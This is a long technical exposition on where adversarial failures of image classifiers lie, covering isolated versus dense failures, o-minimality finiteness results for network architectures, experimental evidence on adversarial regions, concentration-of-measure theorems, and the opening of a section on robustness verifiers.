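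Such arguments assume that the error region has positive probability. A set of isolated failures in a cube has measure zero, so these arguments give no bound on the pass rate for uniformly drawn inputs. That rate can differ greatly between two such sets. With a single failure, almost every input passes at a small enough radius, whereas with failures at the fat Cantor midpoints, at most 1% pass, however small the radius.

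### Failures outside every ball

A passed check gives no information about inputs outside its ball. Suppose a classifier passes at 10,000 test images, and an input z lies outside all 10,000 balls. Changing the classifier's answer at z alone from right to wrong adds an isolated failure without changing the result of any check. A finite set of passes can rule out all such failures only if the balls cover the whole space, and balls around test inputs usually cover very little of a high-dimensional space.

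Every check can pass even when failures are dense in the region outside the checked balls. For example, a classifier could be wrong at every input with rational coordinates outside the closed balls and right everywhere else. The passed checks prove only that the balls contain no failures, and therefore that failures are not dense in the whole space.

Sound local checks can therefore rule out failures that are found everywhere, however small, because such failures would make every check fail. They can still miss failures that are sparse and far from the test inputs.

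How much a distant failure matters depends on where inputs come from. Inputs drawn from a distribution with a density hit any single point with probability zero. But an attacker who may submit any input can submit the failing one, and a check at radius ε doesn't protect against this because it only covers attackers who must stay within ε of a tested input.

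## Can a neural network have isolated failures?

A neural network can have isolated failures, but its continuous scores restrict where they occur. Where the true label is locally constant, a failure can be isolated only if the correct class ties exactly with another class for the highest score. If the true labels are also reasonably well behaved, most architectures in use allow only finitely many isolated failures.

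### A clear failure has a ball of failures around it

Suppose a network fails at x, where the true label is y, and that every input close enough to x also has label y. Suppose also that some wrong class k has a strictly higher score than y at x, so s_k(x) > s_y(x). The difference s_k − s_y is continuous and positive at x, so it stays positive throughout some ball around x, which we can take small enough that every input in it has label y. The network cannot output y anywhere in this ball, though it may output a third class instead of k. Every input in the ball is therefore a failure, so x is not isolated.

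This leaves two ways for a failure to be isolated. First, the true label can change arbitrarily close to x. If the true label is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, a classifier that always answers 0 has exactly one failure. For images, this would require an image whose correct label differs from that of every sufficiently similar image. Second, the correct class and a wrong one can tie for the highest score, with a tie-breaking rule that favours the wrong one.

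### An isolated failure at a tie

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant (the bias) and outputs max(0, z). Two such units are enough for an isolated failure. Let the input be a single number x, and let the right class have the score

|x − a| = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(a − x).

The wrong class always scores 0, and ties go to the wrong class. The right class scores above 0 everywhere except at a, where it also scores 0, so the network fails only at a.

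This failure is isolated only because the right score falls to exactly 0 at x = a. If we lower the score by any c > 0, the network fails wherever |x − a| ≤ c, an interval of width 2c. If we raise it by c, the score is never below c and the failure disappears. The construction works with any number of inputs if we add up |xᵢ − aᵢ| over all of them. For 28×28 images, this takes 1,568 ReLU units, and the network fails only at the image a.

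Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, prove a general result that covers this example. Let D(x) be the right class's score minus the highest other score, in a region where the true label is constant. A ReLU network can compute D, because max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u). Raising the right class's score by b changes D to D + b. They show that, for all but finitely many values of b, every input where D + b = 0 borders both a region where D + b is positive and one where it is negative. Every tie then has clear failures arbitrarily close to it, so it is not isolated. The exceptions come from corners and flat parts of D, and in the example above the only exception is b = 0. Ignoring rounding, an isolated failure can therefore occur only if the bias b exactly equals one of finitely many values.

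### One correct answer can rule out dense failures

The continuity argument also applies to correct answers. If a network classifies x correctly with a positive margin, and the true label is constant near x, then the network is also correct throughout some ball around x. As with a passed check, this ball shows that the failures are not dense, but no verifier is needed. The undefended CIFAR-10 network described earlier has failures close to essentially every test image, but they are not dense if the network classifies even one image correctly with a positive margin and the true label is constant near that image.

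The ball may be extremely small. Brau and colleagues give a guaranteed l2 radius of the margin divided by L√2, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores. With a margin of 0.1 and L = 1000, this is about 0.00007. Changing one pixel by one brightness step moves an image by 1/255 ≈ 0.004, more than fifty times as far. The formula gives only a lower bound, so the nearest change of answer may be much farther away. Likewise, if a wrong class beats the right one by 0.1, every input within about 0.00007 is also a failure as long as the true label doesn't change. Brau and colleagues note that standard feed-forward layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. Attention is still continuous, so the ball exists even where no single L holds for the whole space.

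Continuity alone doesn't rule out failures that are dense and rare. Suppose the right class always scores 0, the wrong class's score at x is the distance from x to the fat Cantor set, and ties go to the right class. The scores are continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The network fails throughout every gap in the set, and these gaps are the dense failures from the earlier example, with a total length of 0.01. On the other 99% of inputs, both classes score 0, so the network is right only because of the tie-breaking rule.

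Continuity also does not limit the number of isolated failures. Suppose the right class's score is the distance from x to the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, the wrong class scores 0, and ties go to the wrong class. The network then has an isolated failure at every 1/n and a non-isolated failure at 0. Both examples need a score with infinitely many bends, which no finite ReLU network can produce.

### ReLU networks have finitely many linear pieces

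Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its weighted sum through unchanged, or off, giving 0. For any given set of on units, the network computes a single linear formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), which are x, y and 0 when y > x > 0. The weighted sums in the second layer are then y − x, y and 0. None of these is negative, so they pass through unchanged. The final layer takes the first minus the second plus the third, which gives −x. The network therefore computes −x throughout this wedge, and other linear formulas elsewhere.

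A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns of on and off units, so it has finitely many linear pieces. In this example, only 7 of the 64 possible patterns occur. Each pattern corresponds to a list of linear inequalities, so the inputs that produce it form a region with flat sides. (The literature has six different definitions of a linear piece, which give this network between three and seven of them.)

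This limits the number of isolated failures. On a linear piece where the true label is y, the network fails wherever some other class scores higher than y, or ties with it and wins the tie-break. For each other class, this condition adds one linear inequality, so the failures in the piece are a union of convex sets, at most nine if there are ten classes. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it either is a single point or has no isolated points. Each set can therefore contribute at most one isolated failure. If the true label changes within a piece, we can divide the piece further, and the total stays finite as long as the regions of constant label also consist of finitely many flat-sided parts.

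Under the same condition, failures cannot be both dense and rare. Taking the closure of a convex set adds only boundary points, which have measure zero. If finitely many convex sets are dense in the cube, their closures cover it, so the sets themselves cover all of it except a set of measure zero. A ReLU network with dense failures would therefore be wrong on almost every input.

### Networks with curved functions

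Many networks also use exponentials and other curved functions, so their pieces are not linear. Mathematical logic offers a more general way to prove finiteness. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets, in every number of dimensions, that meets these conditions:

- it includes every set that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe;
- unions, intersections and complements of its sets stay in the family, as do products and projections (the shadow of a disc on a line, for example);
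- its only sets on the number line are finite unions of points and intervals.

A set is definable if it belongs to the family, and a function is definable if its graph does. The last condition prevents endless oscillation. The whole numbers are not definable in any o-minimal structure because they are infinitely many separate points. The sine function on the real line is not definable either, because it equals zero at infinitely many separate points.

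On the number line, this removes the distinctions that made the earlier examples possible. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, state that for a definable set on the line, being finite, discrete, countable, nowhere dense and of measure zero are equivalent. Such a set is a finite union of points and intervals, so it either contains an interval of positive length and has none of these properties, or consists of finitely many points and has all of them. The rationals, the Cantor set and the fat Cantor set are therefore not definable.

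In higher dimensions, every definable set is a union of finitely many connected cells. In the plane, a cell is a point, an open vertical segment, part of the graph of a continuous function, or the region between two such graphs. A definable set therefore has finitely many connected pieces. Each point of a discrete set is a separate piece, so a discrete failure set that is definable must be finite.

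What Bareilles and colleagues call the Small Frontier Theorem rules out definable failure sets that, like the rationals, are dense but have measure zero. The frontier of a set consists of the points in its closure that are not in the set, and a definable set's frontier has a lower dimension than the set. If failures are dense in the cube, their closure is the whole cube, so their frontier is the set of inputs that the network gets right. That set has a dimension below d and so has measure zero. The same argument works within any ball, so a definable failure set that is dense in some region, however far from any tested input, includes all of that region except a set of measure zero.

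### Which architectures are definable

Compositions of functions that are definable in the same structure are also definable in it. In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) use this to show that a feed-forward network is definable if all its components are. Their proof follows the computation from the input, one component at a time. They then check that each standard component is definable.

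| Component | Definable? |
|---|---|
| Linear and convolutional layers, skip connections | Yes |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, Swish, SwiGLU | Yes |
| Softmax attention | Yes, with a fixed number of positions |
| Normalisation, average and max pooling | Yes |
| Top-k selection and hard-routed experts | Yes, if the experts are definable |
| Sine and cosine position codes | Yes, with fixed frequencies and a bounded range of positions |
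| Recurrence | Only when unrolled for a fixed number of steps |

The result covers ordinary multilayer networks, convolutional networks, graph networks of fixed size, and transformers with a fixed sequence length. In the transformer theorem, the inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so finiteness is trivial because there are only finitely many such sequences. Finiteness matters for transformers whose inputs vary continuously, such as image patches, and the results for attention and normalisation also cover real-valued inputs.

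Kratsios and colleagues also treat the weights as variables. For a two-class network with one output, they prove that the region where the output is at most 0 has at most K connected pieces, where K is the same for all weights. If the true labels are definable, the same argument gives a single limit on the number of isolated failures for all networks with a given architecture, so training cannot push the number past it, however large the weights become. The theorem does not give a value for K.

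Few common activation functions fall outside this framework. Bareilles and colleagues estimate that about 89% of the 400 functions in a survey are definable in one of the structures they consider. Another 5% are less clear, and the remaining 6% use sine or cosine without restriction. They also note that a network's components must all be definable in the same structure, because combining two o-minimal structures can produce one that is not o-minimal. A single structure contains nearly all the usual functions, including the exact form of GELU, an activation function that the GPT models use.

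### Where the finiteness result stops

**True labels.** The failure set depends on the true labels as well as the network, so both must be definable. If the true label is 1 at every point 1/n and 0 elsewhere, a network that always answers 0 has infinitely many isolated failures. In *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures*, Kinn and Petersen (2026) study classification tasks whose label regions are definable. Definability is reasonable to assume for images but, like local constancy, it is still an assumption about the world.

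**Unbounded recurrence.** Suppose a program takes a number x greater than 0 and at most 1, and doubles it until it exceeds 1/2. It then applies the tie example with a = 1, so it fails only if the final value is exactly 1. The program therefore has infinitely many isolated failures, at x = 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it is limited to 100 doublings, it has only 101 failures.

**Sine functions.** If the right class scores |sin x|, the wrong class scores 0 and ties go to the wrong class, the network fails at every multiple of π. That gives infinitely many failures on the whole line but finitely many in any bounded interval. Images lie in a bounded cube, so for any fixed weights, a network that applies sine to ordinary weighted sums has a definable failure set there if the labels are definable. But no single limit on the number of isolated failures holds for all weights, because sin(wx) crosses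 zero more often as w grows. If the network can also divide, it can have infinitely many isolated failures even in a bounded interval, since sin(1/x) crosses zero infinitely often between 0 and 1.

**Hard thresholds.** A threshold unit outputs 1 when its input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Let the wrong score be

step(x − a) + step(a − x) − 1,

which equals 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. If the right score is always 0.5, the network fails only at a, and it does so by a margin of 0.5. Small shifts in the scores neither widen this failure nor remove it. Without continuity, then, an isolated failure need not be a tie, and a correct answer with a positive margin need not have a failure-free ball around it. But functions defined by cases remain definable, as Bareilles and colleagues note, so the failures still have finitely many pieces. This matters for networks that send each input to one of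 several experts, because their scores can jump where the choice of expert changes.

### Finite can still mean close to every image

A finite set of failures can come within any chosen distance of every image. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2023) uses layers that fold the input cube onto itself. To fold one pixel value u in half, a layer computes 2 ReLU(u) − 4 ReLU(u − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 as u goes to 1. Folding all 784 pixels of a 28×28 image takes 1,568 units. This divides the cube into 2^784 (about 10^236) smaller cubes and stretches each one over the whole cube.

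If we add the tie example after the fold, with a as the image whose pixels are all 1/2, the network fails at every image that folds onto a. Each small cube contains exactly one such image, so 3,136 units are enough for about 10^236 isolated failures.

With seven folding layers, the network has 12,544 units and fails at exactly those images whose pixel values are all odd multiples of 1/256, about 10^1652 images in total. Each failure is isolated, because the nearest other one is 1/128 away in l∞ distance, yet every image in the cube is within 1/256 of a failure. If the true label is the same throughout the cube, a sound check at radius 1/256 or more cannot pass at any image. The usual CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, is about eight times 1/256. The failures are not dense, so some checks at radii smaller than 1/256 can pass.

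These isolated failures depend on exact ties, but the pattern persists without them. Lowering the right score by 0.4 turns each point into a small solid pocket. The pockets stay separate and together fill less than 10^−2000 of the cube's volume. This is close to the 2013 description of low-probability pockets near virtually every image. Because the weights were set by hand, the example shows that the architecture allows such failures but not that training produces them.

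Ergen and Grillo show that the number of separate pieces in a decision region can grow exponentially with depth. If the depth and number of inputs are fixed, it grows at most polynomially with the layer widths. In their examples, small changes to the weights don't change the number of pieces.

Networks can approximate scores whose failures are dense. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a mild condition on how networks combine, a definable class of feed-forward networks can approximate every continuous function on a cube if and only if it includes a component that is not affine (a linear map plus a constant). So a sequence of ReLU networks can approximate the fat Cantor scores ever more closely. Each network has finitely many pieces, and only the limit has failures that are both dense and rare.

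Counting the linear pieces of a given network is usually impractical. Stargalla and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can count them exactly, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Under similar assumptions, no such algorithm can even estimate the number to within an exponential factor for networks with two or more hidden layers.

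## Where do the failures of trained networks lie?

The networks with isolated failures in the last section had weights set by hand. For trained networks, the dispute has been about solid regions of failure, not single points. One view is that tiny pockets of failure are scattered throughout the space. The other is that the regions are broad and their edges pass close to most images.

### The linear explanation

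Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. Two of them had worked on the 2013 paper, but they now rejected the idea that adversarial examples are scattered finely through space, like the rationals among the real numbers.

Their explanation starts with a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the w's are fixed weights. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε increases the score most by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by εmn, so the total effect grows in proportion to n even though the limit on each input stays the same. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.06, the score changes by about 4.7. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the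 effects would mostly cancel and the typical change would be about 0.17.

A classifier that compares two linear scores has a flat boundary between its answers. Once a change moves an image across this boundary, going further in the same direction never brings it back. The failures therefore continue in that direction until the true label changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues then treated real networks as linear. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the network's loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this made a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also varied the length of the step and found that the failures along the line it follows form unbroken stretches.

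Goodfellow and colleagues also based an argument on the mistakes that different models share. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and passed them to a softmax classifier, which has linear scores. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. If failures occurred only at very precise locations, there would be little reason to expect two models to share them, let alone choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, though they accepted that this doesn't explain every shared mistake.

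This is good evidence that large regions of failure exist, but weaker evidence that small ones don't. The unbroken stretches lie along one line per image, chosen because the loss rises in that direction. A step of 0.25 per pixel is also about four times the average distortion in the 2013 experiments, so it could skip over a small failure region near the image.

### How many directions lead to a failure?

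Later researchers asked how far the regions extend in other directions. Tabacof and Valle, in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2016), and Tramèr and colleagues, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), examined how networks respond near adversarial examples. Paiton and colleagues take this work to suggest that the inputs around an adversarial example are often adversarial too.

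Tramèr and colleagues estimated a dimension by building a set of mutually perpendicular directions, all partly aligned with one successful attack. Finding many such directions does not require a complicated boundary. If a flat boundary lies at distance d from an image, then k mutually perpendicular directions, all at the same angle to the shortest route, can reach it at distance d√k. An attacker who can go a distance of 5d can therefore use 25 such directions.

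The method is flawed, however, because it clips an altered image's pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 before passing the image to the network, which changes the direction of the alteration. Paiton and colleagues checked the angles on 100 MNIST test images and found that no pair of clipped directions was exactly perpendicular. Counting these directions therefore doesn't give the dimension of a subspace. Their paper doesn't give a corrected count, so the size of the error is unclear.

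### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the search itself to stay within the pixel limits and keep the directions at right angles. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest change that produced a wrong answer, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 directions for every image and stopped there because of the computation required.

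The search is approximate, so each length is an upper bound on the true distance. The table shows how many images out of 100 each direction turned into failures within a given l2 length. The counts are calculated from the paper's accuracies, divided by the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Length of change (l2) | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
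|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. Moving a seventh of that distance in the tenth direction was enough to make the ordinarily trained network misclassify 89 of the 100 images.

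For a purely linear classifier with one flat boundary, an exact search would find only one direction, because any direction perpendicular to the shortest route never meets the boundary. With ten classes, a linear classifier has nine boundaries between the right answer and a wrong one, so an exact search would find at most nine directions (leaving aside the pixel limits). An approximate search could find some more at greater distances, but finding 50 for every image suggests that the boundary curves around the image. The linear explanation may account for the nearest failures but not for the boundary's whole shape.

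Failures along perpendicular directions could still be separate spikes, with no failures between them. To test this, Paiton and colleagues chose 100 random directions within each subspace spanned by the first few changes, and located the boundary along each by binary search. As they added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. Between two of the original directions, the boundary was usually not much farther away than along the directions themselves, though less often it was much farther.

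Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the boundary flatter and its distance from the images more even across random directions. It also increased the measured distances, although the paper's abstract could be read as saying that adversarial training reduces them. A much larger network gave similar results, and the training method mattered far more than the architecture or the test accuracy.

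These measurements have several limits. Paiton and colleagues recorded a distance only when the boundary lay within the pixel limits, which for the ordinarily trained network happened in as few as 40% of the random directions. Fifty dimensions are also few out of 3,072. A random direction in the full space has only about √(50/3072), or 13%, of its length inside any given 50-dimensional subspace, which is partly why random noise seldom reaches these failures. Binary search locates the point where the answer changes but doesn't measure how far the failures continue beyond it.

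The MNIST results fit the picture of broad, thick regions less well than the CIFAR-10 results do. For more than 95% of the MNIST test images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Most of the adversarial examples lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits on pixel values, perhaps because most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1. These thin regions are still solid, and nothing here suggests isolated points.

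### Spread is not volume

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) looks at entire classes instead of the surroundings of single images. For each class, it considers the confident set, which contains every image that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. This set differs from the failure set because it includes images that the network classifies correctly. But if a picture of a dog lies very close to the confident set for "cat", it lies very close to a failure.

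To sample the set, they started from an image of uniform random noise and changed it step by step to raise the probability of the class, stopping when it passed 0.9. From up to a million samples they computed the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and the λ's are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. It therefore gives a kind of effective dimension.

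The confident sets of the undefended CIFAR-10 network described at the start had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Another method, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the confident sets and about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had lower effective dimensions, but even the best had dimensions of about 250. Samples from most of the confident sets look like noise. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the classes with the lowest dimensions show recognisable animals, including deer from a set with an effective dimension of 80.

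Salvatore and colleagues conclude from these figures that a confident set fills nearly all of image space, and that this is why every image lies close to it. The dimension estimates do not establish this, for several reasons.

**Every confident set has full dimension.** By the continuity argument in the last section, an image with a probability of 0.91 has a ball of images around it with probabilities above 0.9. Every nonempty confident set is therefore 3,072-dimensional in the ordinary geometric sense, for both the robust and the fragile networks. The difference between 250 and 3,060 reflects how evenly the samples vary in different directions.

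**A set can have the highest possible participation ratio and no volume.** One example is the set of points reached from the centre of the cube by raising or lowering a single pixel value by a fixed small amount. These 6,144 points vary equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is exactly 3,072, but their volume is zero. Replacing each point with a tiny ball makes the volume positive, though still as small as we like, and barely changes the ratio.

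**The starting noise has nearly the same ratio.** A million images of uniform noise, without any network, would have a participation ratio of about 3072/(1 + 3072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063. If the search moves each noise image only slightly before the probability passes 0.9, the samples keep the spread of the noise, however large or small the confident set is.

**On average, the ten confident sets each fill at most a tenth of the cube.** The network can't give an image a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the sets don't overlap and their volumes add up to at most 1, the volume of the cube. Yet all ten have an effective dimension near 3,060.

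The same experiments do give evidence of nearness. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far each noise image had to move to reach a confident set. The average squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the lowest effective dimension and fell towards zero for those with the highest. For the truck class, they also started from photographs of other objects and found slightly shorter distances than from noise.

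They support the link between dimension and distance with a simple model, in which the confident set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes a term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The model reproduces the trend but not the size of real adversarial changes, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, far more than the 0.25 that was enough to fool an ordinary network in the experiments of Paiton and colleagues.

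### How a small region can be near almost everything

In the earlier example of images with a high average pixel value, concentration of measure put a rare set of failures close to most inputs. The effect is easy to calculate on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. If we pick a point on it at random, its first coordinate follows a bell curve almost exactly, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018.

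Suppose the failures are all points whose first coordinate is more than three standard deviations above 0 (about 0.054). They form a cap around one pole that covers 0.13% of the sphere's surface. Moving a typical point a distance of 0.11 towards that pole raises its first coordinate by about six standard deviations, so any point that started above −0.054 ends up in the cap. These points make up 99.87% of the sphere. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, so nearly every point is much closer to a failure than to another random point.

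The cap is a single thick region, and it isn't dense. The opposite pole is about 1.45 from the nearest failure, so a sound check there passes at any smaller radius. But a random sample would rarely include a point that far from a failure.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar when they gave 1,000 images of Gaussian noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network assigned some class a probability above 0.5 for 93.4% of the images. About half of these confident answers were "frog", and none was "truck" or "airplane". So the region that the network confidently labels "truck" probably contains less than 0.3% of such noise. Yet a single gradient step from a noise image towards "truck" succeeded every time. For "airplane", the hardest class, one step worked 24.7% of the time.

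Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere's surface, a cap also has the fewest points within any given distance of it. If the same 0.13% were broken into scattered pockets, at least as many points would lie within 0.11 of a failure. Concentration of measure therefore explains why failures are nearby whether they form pockets or broad regions, so it can't settle which of the two a network has.

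Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this geometry into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose the inputs lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and a classifier gives the answer c on at most half of it. Let V be the highest density of class c relative to a uniform distribution. Then a random input from class c is either misclassified or within ε of an input with a different answer, with probability at least

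1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The proof has three steps:

1. The inputs where the answer is not c cover at least half of the sphere. Among sets of at least that size, a half sphere has the fewest points within ε of it.
2. The points farther than ε from a half sphere make up at most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface, so the inputs that are safely inside region c make up no more than that.
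3. Class c is nowhere more than V times as dense as the uniform distribution, so the probability that one of its inputs is safe is at most V times this share.

With n = 3,072, V = 10 and ε = 0.1, only about one input in a million can be safe. The theorem covers every classifier, including a perfect one, however it was trained. The distance here is along the sphere's surface, and the straight-line distance is never longer, so the conclusion also holds for l2.

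Images lie in a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound. For l2 distance, the probability is at least

1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class on the cube. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected the exponent, which has an extra factor of 2 in the published theorem.) If ten classes each spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, then U = 10, and at ε = 1 at least 93% of the inputs in any class that the classifier assigns at most half the cube are misclassified or have a different answer within reach. Two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart. For l∞, the corresponding bound is nearly useless. At ε = 8/255, the term after the minus sign is greater than 1 even for U = 1, so all that follows is that a probability is at least some negative number.

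### Real images are not spread out

These theorems depend on V or U being moderate, meaning that a class is spread over much of the space. But natural images occupy a tiny part of the cube, where their density is enormous, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. In a thought experiment, they replace every pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by b², but they prove that it only rescales the problem. Every classifier of the original images has failures within ε of a given share of them if and only if every classifier of the enlarged images has failures within bε of the same share. The density U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. They also compared 56×56 MNIST images with CIFAR-10 images,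 which have nearly the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robustness requires concentrated data, meaning that most of the probability lies in a very small volume. (This is different from concentration of measure.) Suppose inputs lie in the unit ball in n dimensions and some classifier has a robust error rate of at most δ at l2 radius ε. Then for at least one class, a set of volume at most C exp(−nε) contains at least 1 − δ of that class's probability, where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 10^−133.

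Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore prove a converse with a stronger condition. A robust classifier exists if each class has most of its probability in its own set and little of it within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

In one of their examples, class 1 clusters around a point P so that the distance from P, measured along the surface, is uniform between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is unbounded at P, so V is infinite and the sphere theorem guarantees nothing. A robust classifier is easy to find. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of class 2 lies about a quarter turn from P, a distance of 1.57. If we put the boundary at distance 0.8 from P, all of class 1 and all but about 0.004% of class 2 are at least 0.7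 from the boundary.

This shows that high dimension does not make nearby failures inevitable, but not that anyone can train a network without them. The theorems of Pal and colleagues establish when a robust classifier exists but don't, in general, provide a way to find one.

### What happens as images get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both sides of this argument on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They shrank high-resolution images to vary the number of pixels while keeping the content the same. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four image sizes and three datasets.

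They first estimated how small a region each class occupies. For images from 32×32 to 96×96 pixels, they fitted the smallest box around each class's samples, with sides along the samples' principal directions, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at the smallest size to 2.91 at the largest. At 96×96 pixels, where n = 27,648, this average gives a volume of about e^−80,000. If a class is that dense, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about realistic changes.

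The exact volumes are somewhat uncertain. To get enough samples, the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals (300 per class for the seeds). A box around altered copies of 300 photographs could easily be much smaller than one around every photograph of the same kind of seed. But the volumes are so tiny that the general conclusion probably still holds.

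The theory therefore leaves open whether larger images must be easier to attack, but in the experiments they were. The researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, this measure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

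A smaller change per pixel doesn't necessarily mean that failures are closer in l2 distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels. For the food photographs, the figures correspond to an l2 distance of about 2.0 at the smallest size and 5.2 at the largest, so failures were farther away in the larger images. But distances between images also grow with the number of pixels. The block argument of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that making an image 6.25 times as wide and as tall, with no new detail, should multiply the distance to failure by 6.25. The distance actually grew by a factor of about 2.6, so failures did come closer relative to the scale of the images.

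Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the boundary's nearness to the images comes from how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or from the architecture of the networks. The answer matters for what better training could achieve. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther away, so at least some of the nearness comes from ordinary training and not from the images.

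On colour photographs, the evidence favours thick regions of failure that pass close to most inputs over finely scattered pockets, although none of these experiments could exclude a few small pockets as well. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the search found a failure within 0.25 of 98 images out of 100, but within 0.1 of only 46. If failures were dense, there would be one within any distance of every input, however small, and the continuity argument in the last section almost rules that out.

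## How does a verifier prove that a neighbourhood holds no failure?

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball, without testing the inputs one by one. If that bound is positive, the answer is the same throughout the ball. Because the bound covers every input, it also accounts for isolated failures, which a random sample would almost never hit.

As before, we assume that the classifier is right at the centre, that the true label is constant in the ball, and that ties go to the wrong class. Let D(x) be the right class's score minus the highest wrong score. The ball is free of failures exactly when the minimum of D over it is positive. That minimum is usually hard to compute, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive bound proves that the ball contains no failures. If the bound is zero or less, the true minimum may still be positive,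 so the verifier returns "unknown".

Such a verifier can therefore err only by failing to prove a ball that holds no failure. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call this a false negative, and show that a false positive is impossible because the bound is always on the safe side of the true worst case. So if several sound verifiers examine the same ball, only one needs to succeed to prove that it holds no failure. They ran a fast verifier on an MNIST network first, and a slower one only on the images the first didn't certify. At most 48% of the images could have been robust. The slower verifier alone certified 22% in 156 minutes, and the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes.

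### Interval bounds by hand

Take a network with two inputs, u and v, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(u + v) and h₂ = ReLU(u − v).

The right class always scores 1 and the wrong class scores h₁ + h₂, so the difference is D = 1 − h₁ − h₂. We check the l∞ ball around the point u = v = 0, where D = 1.

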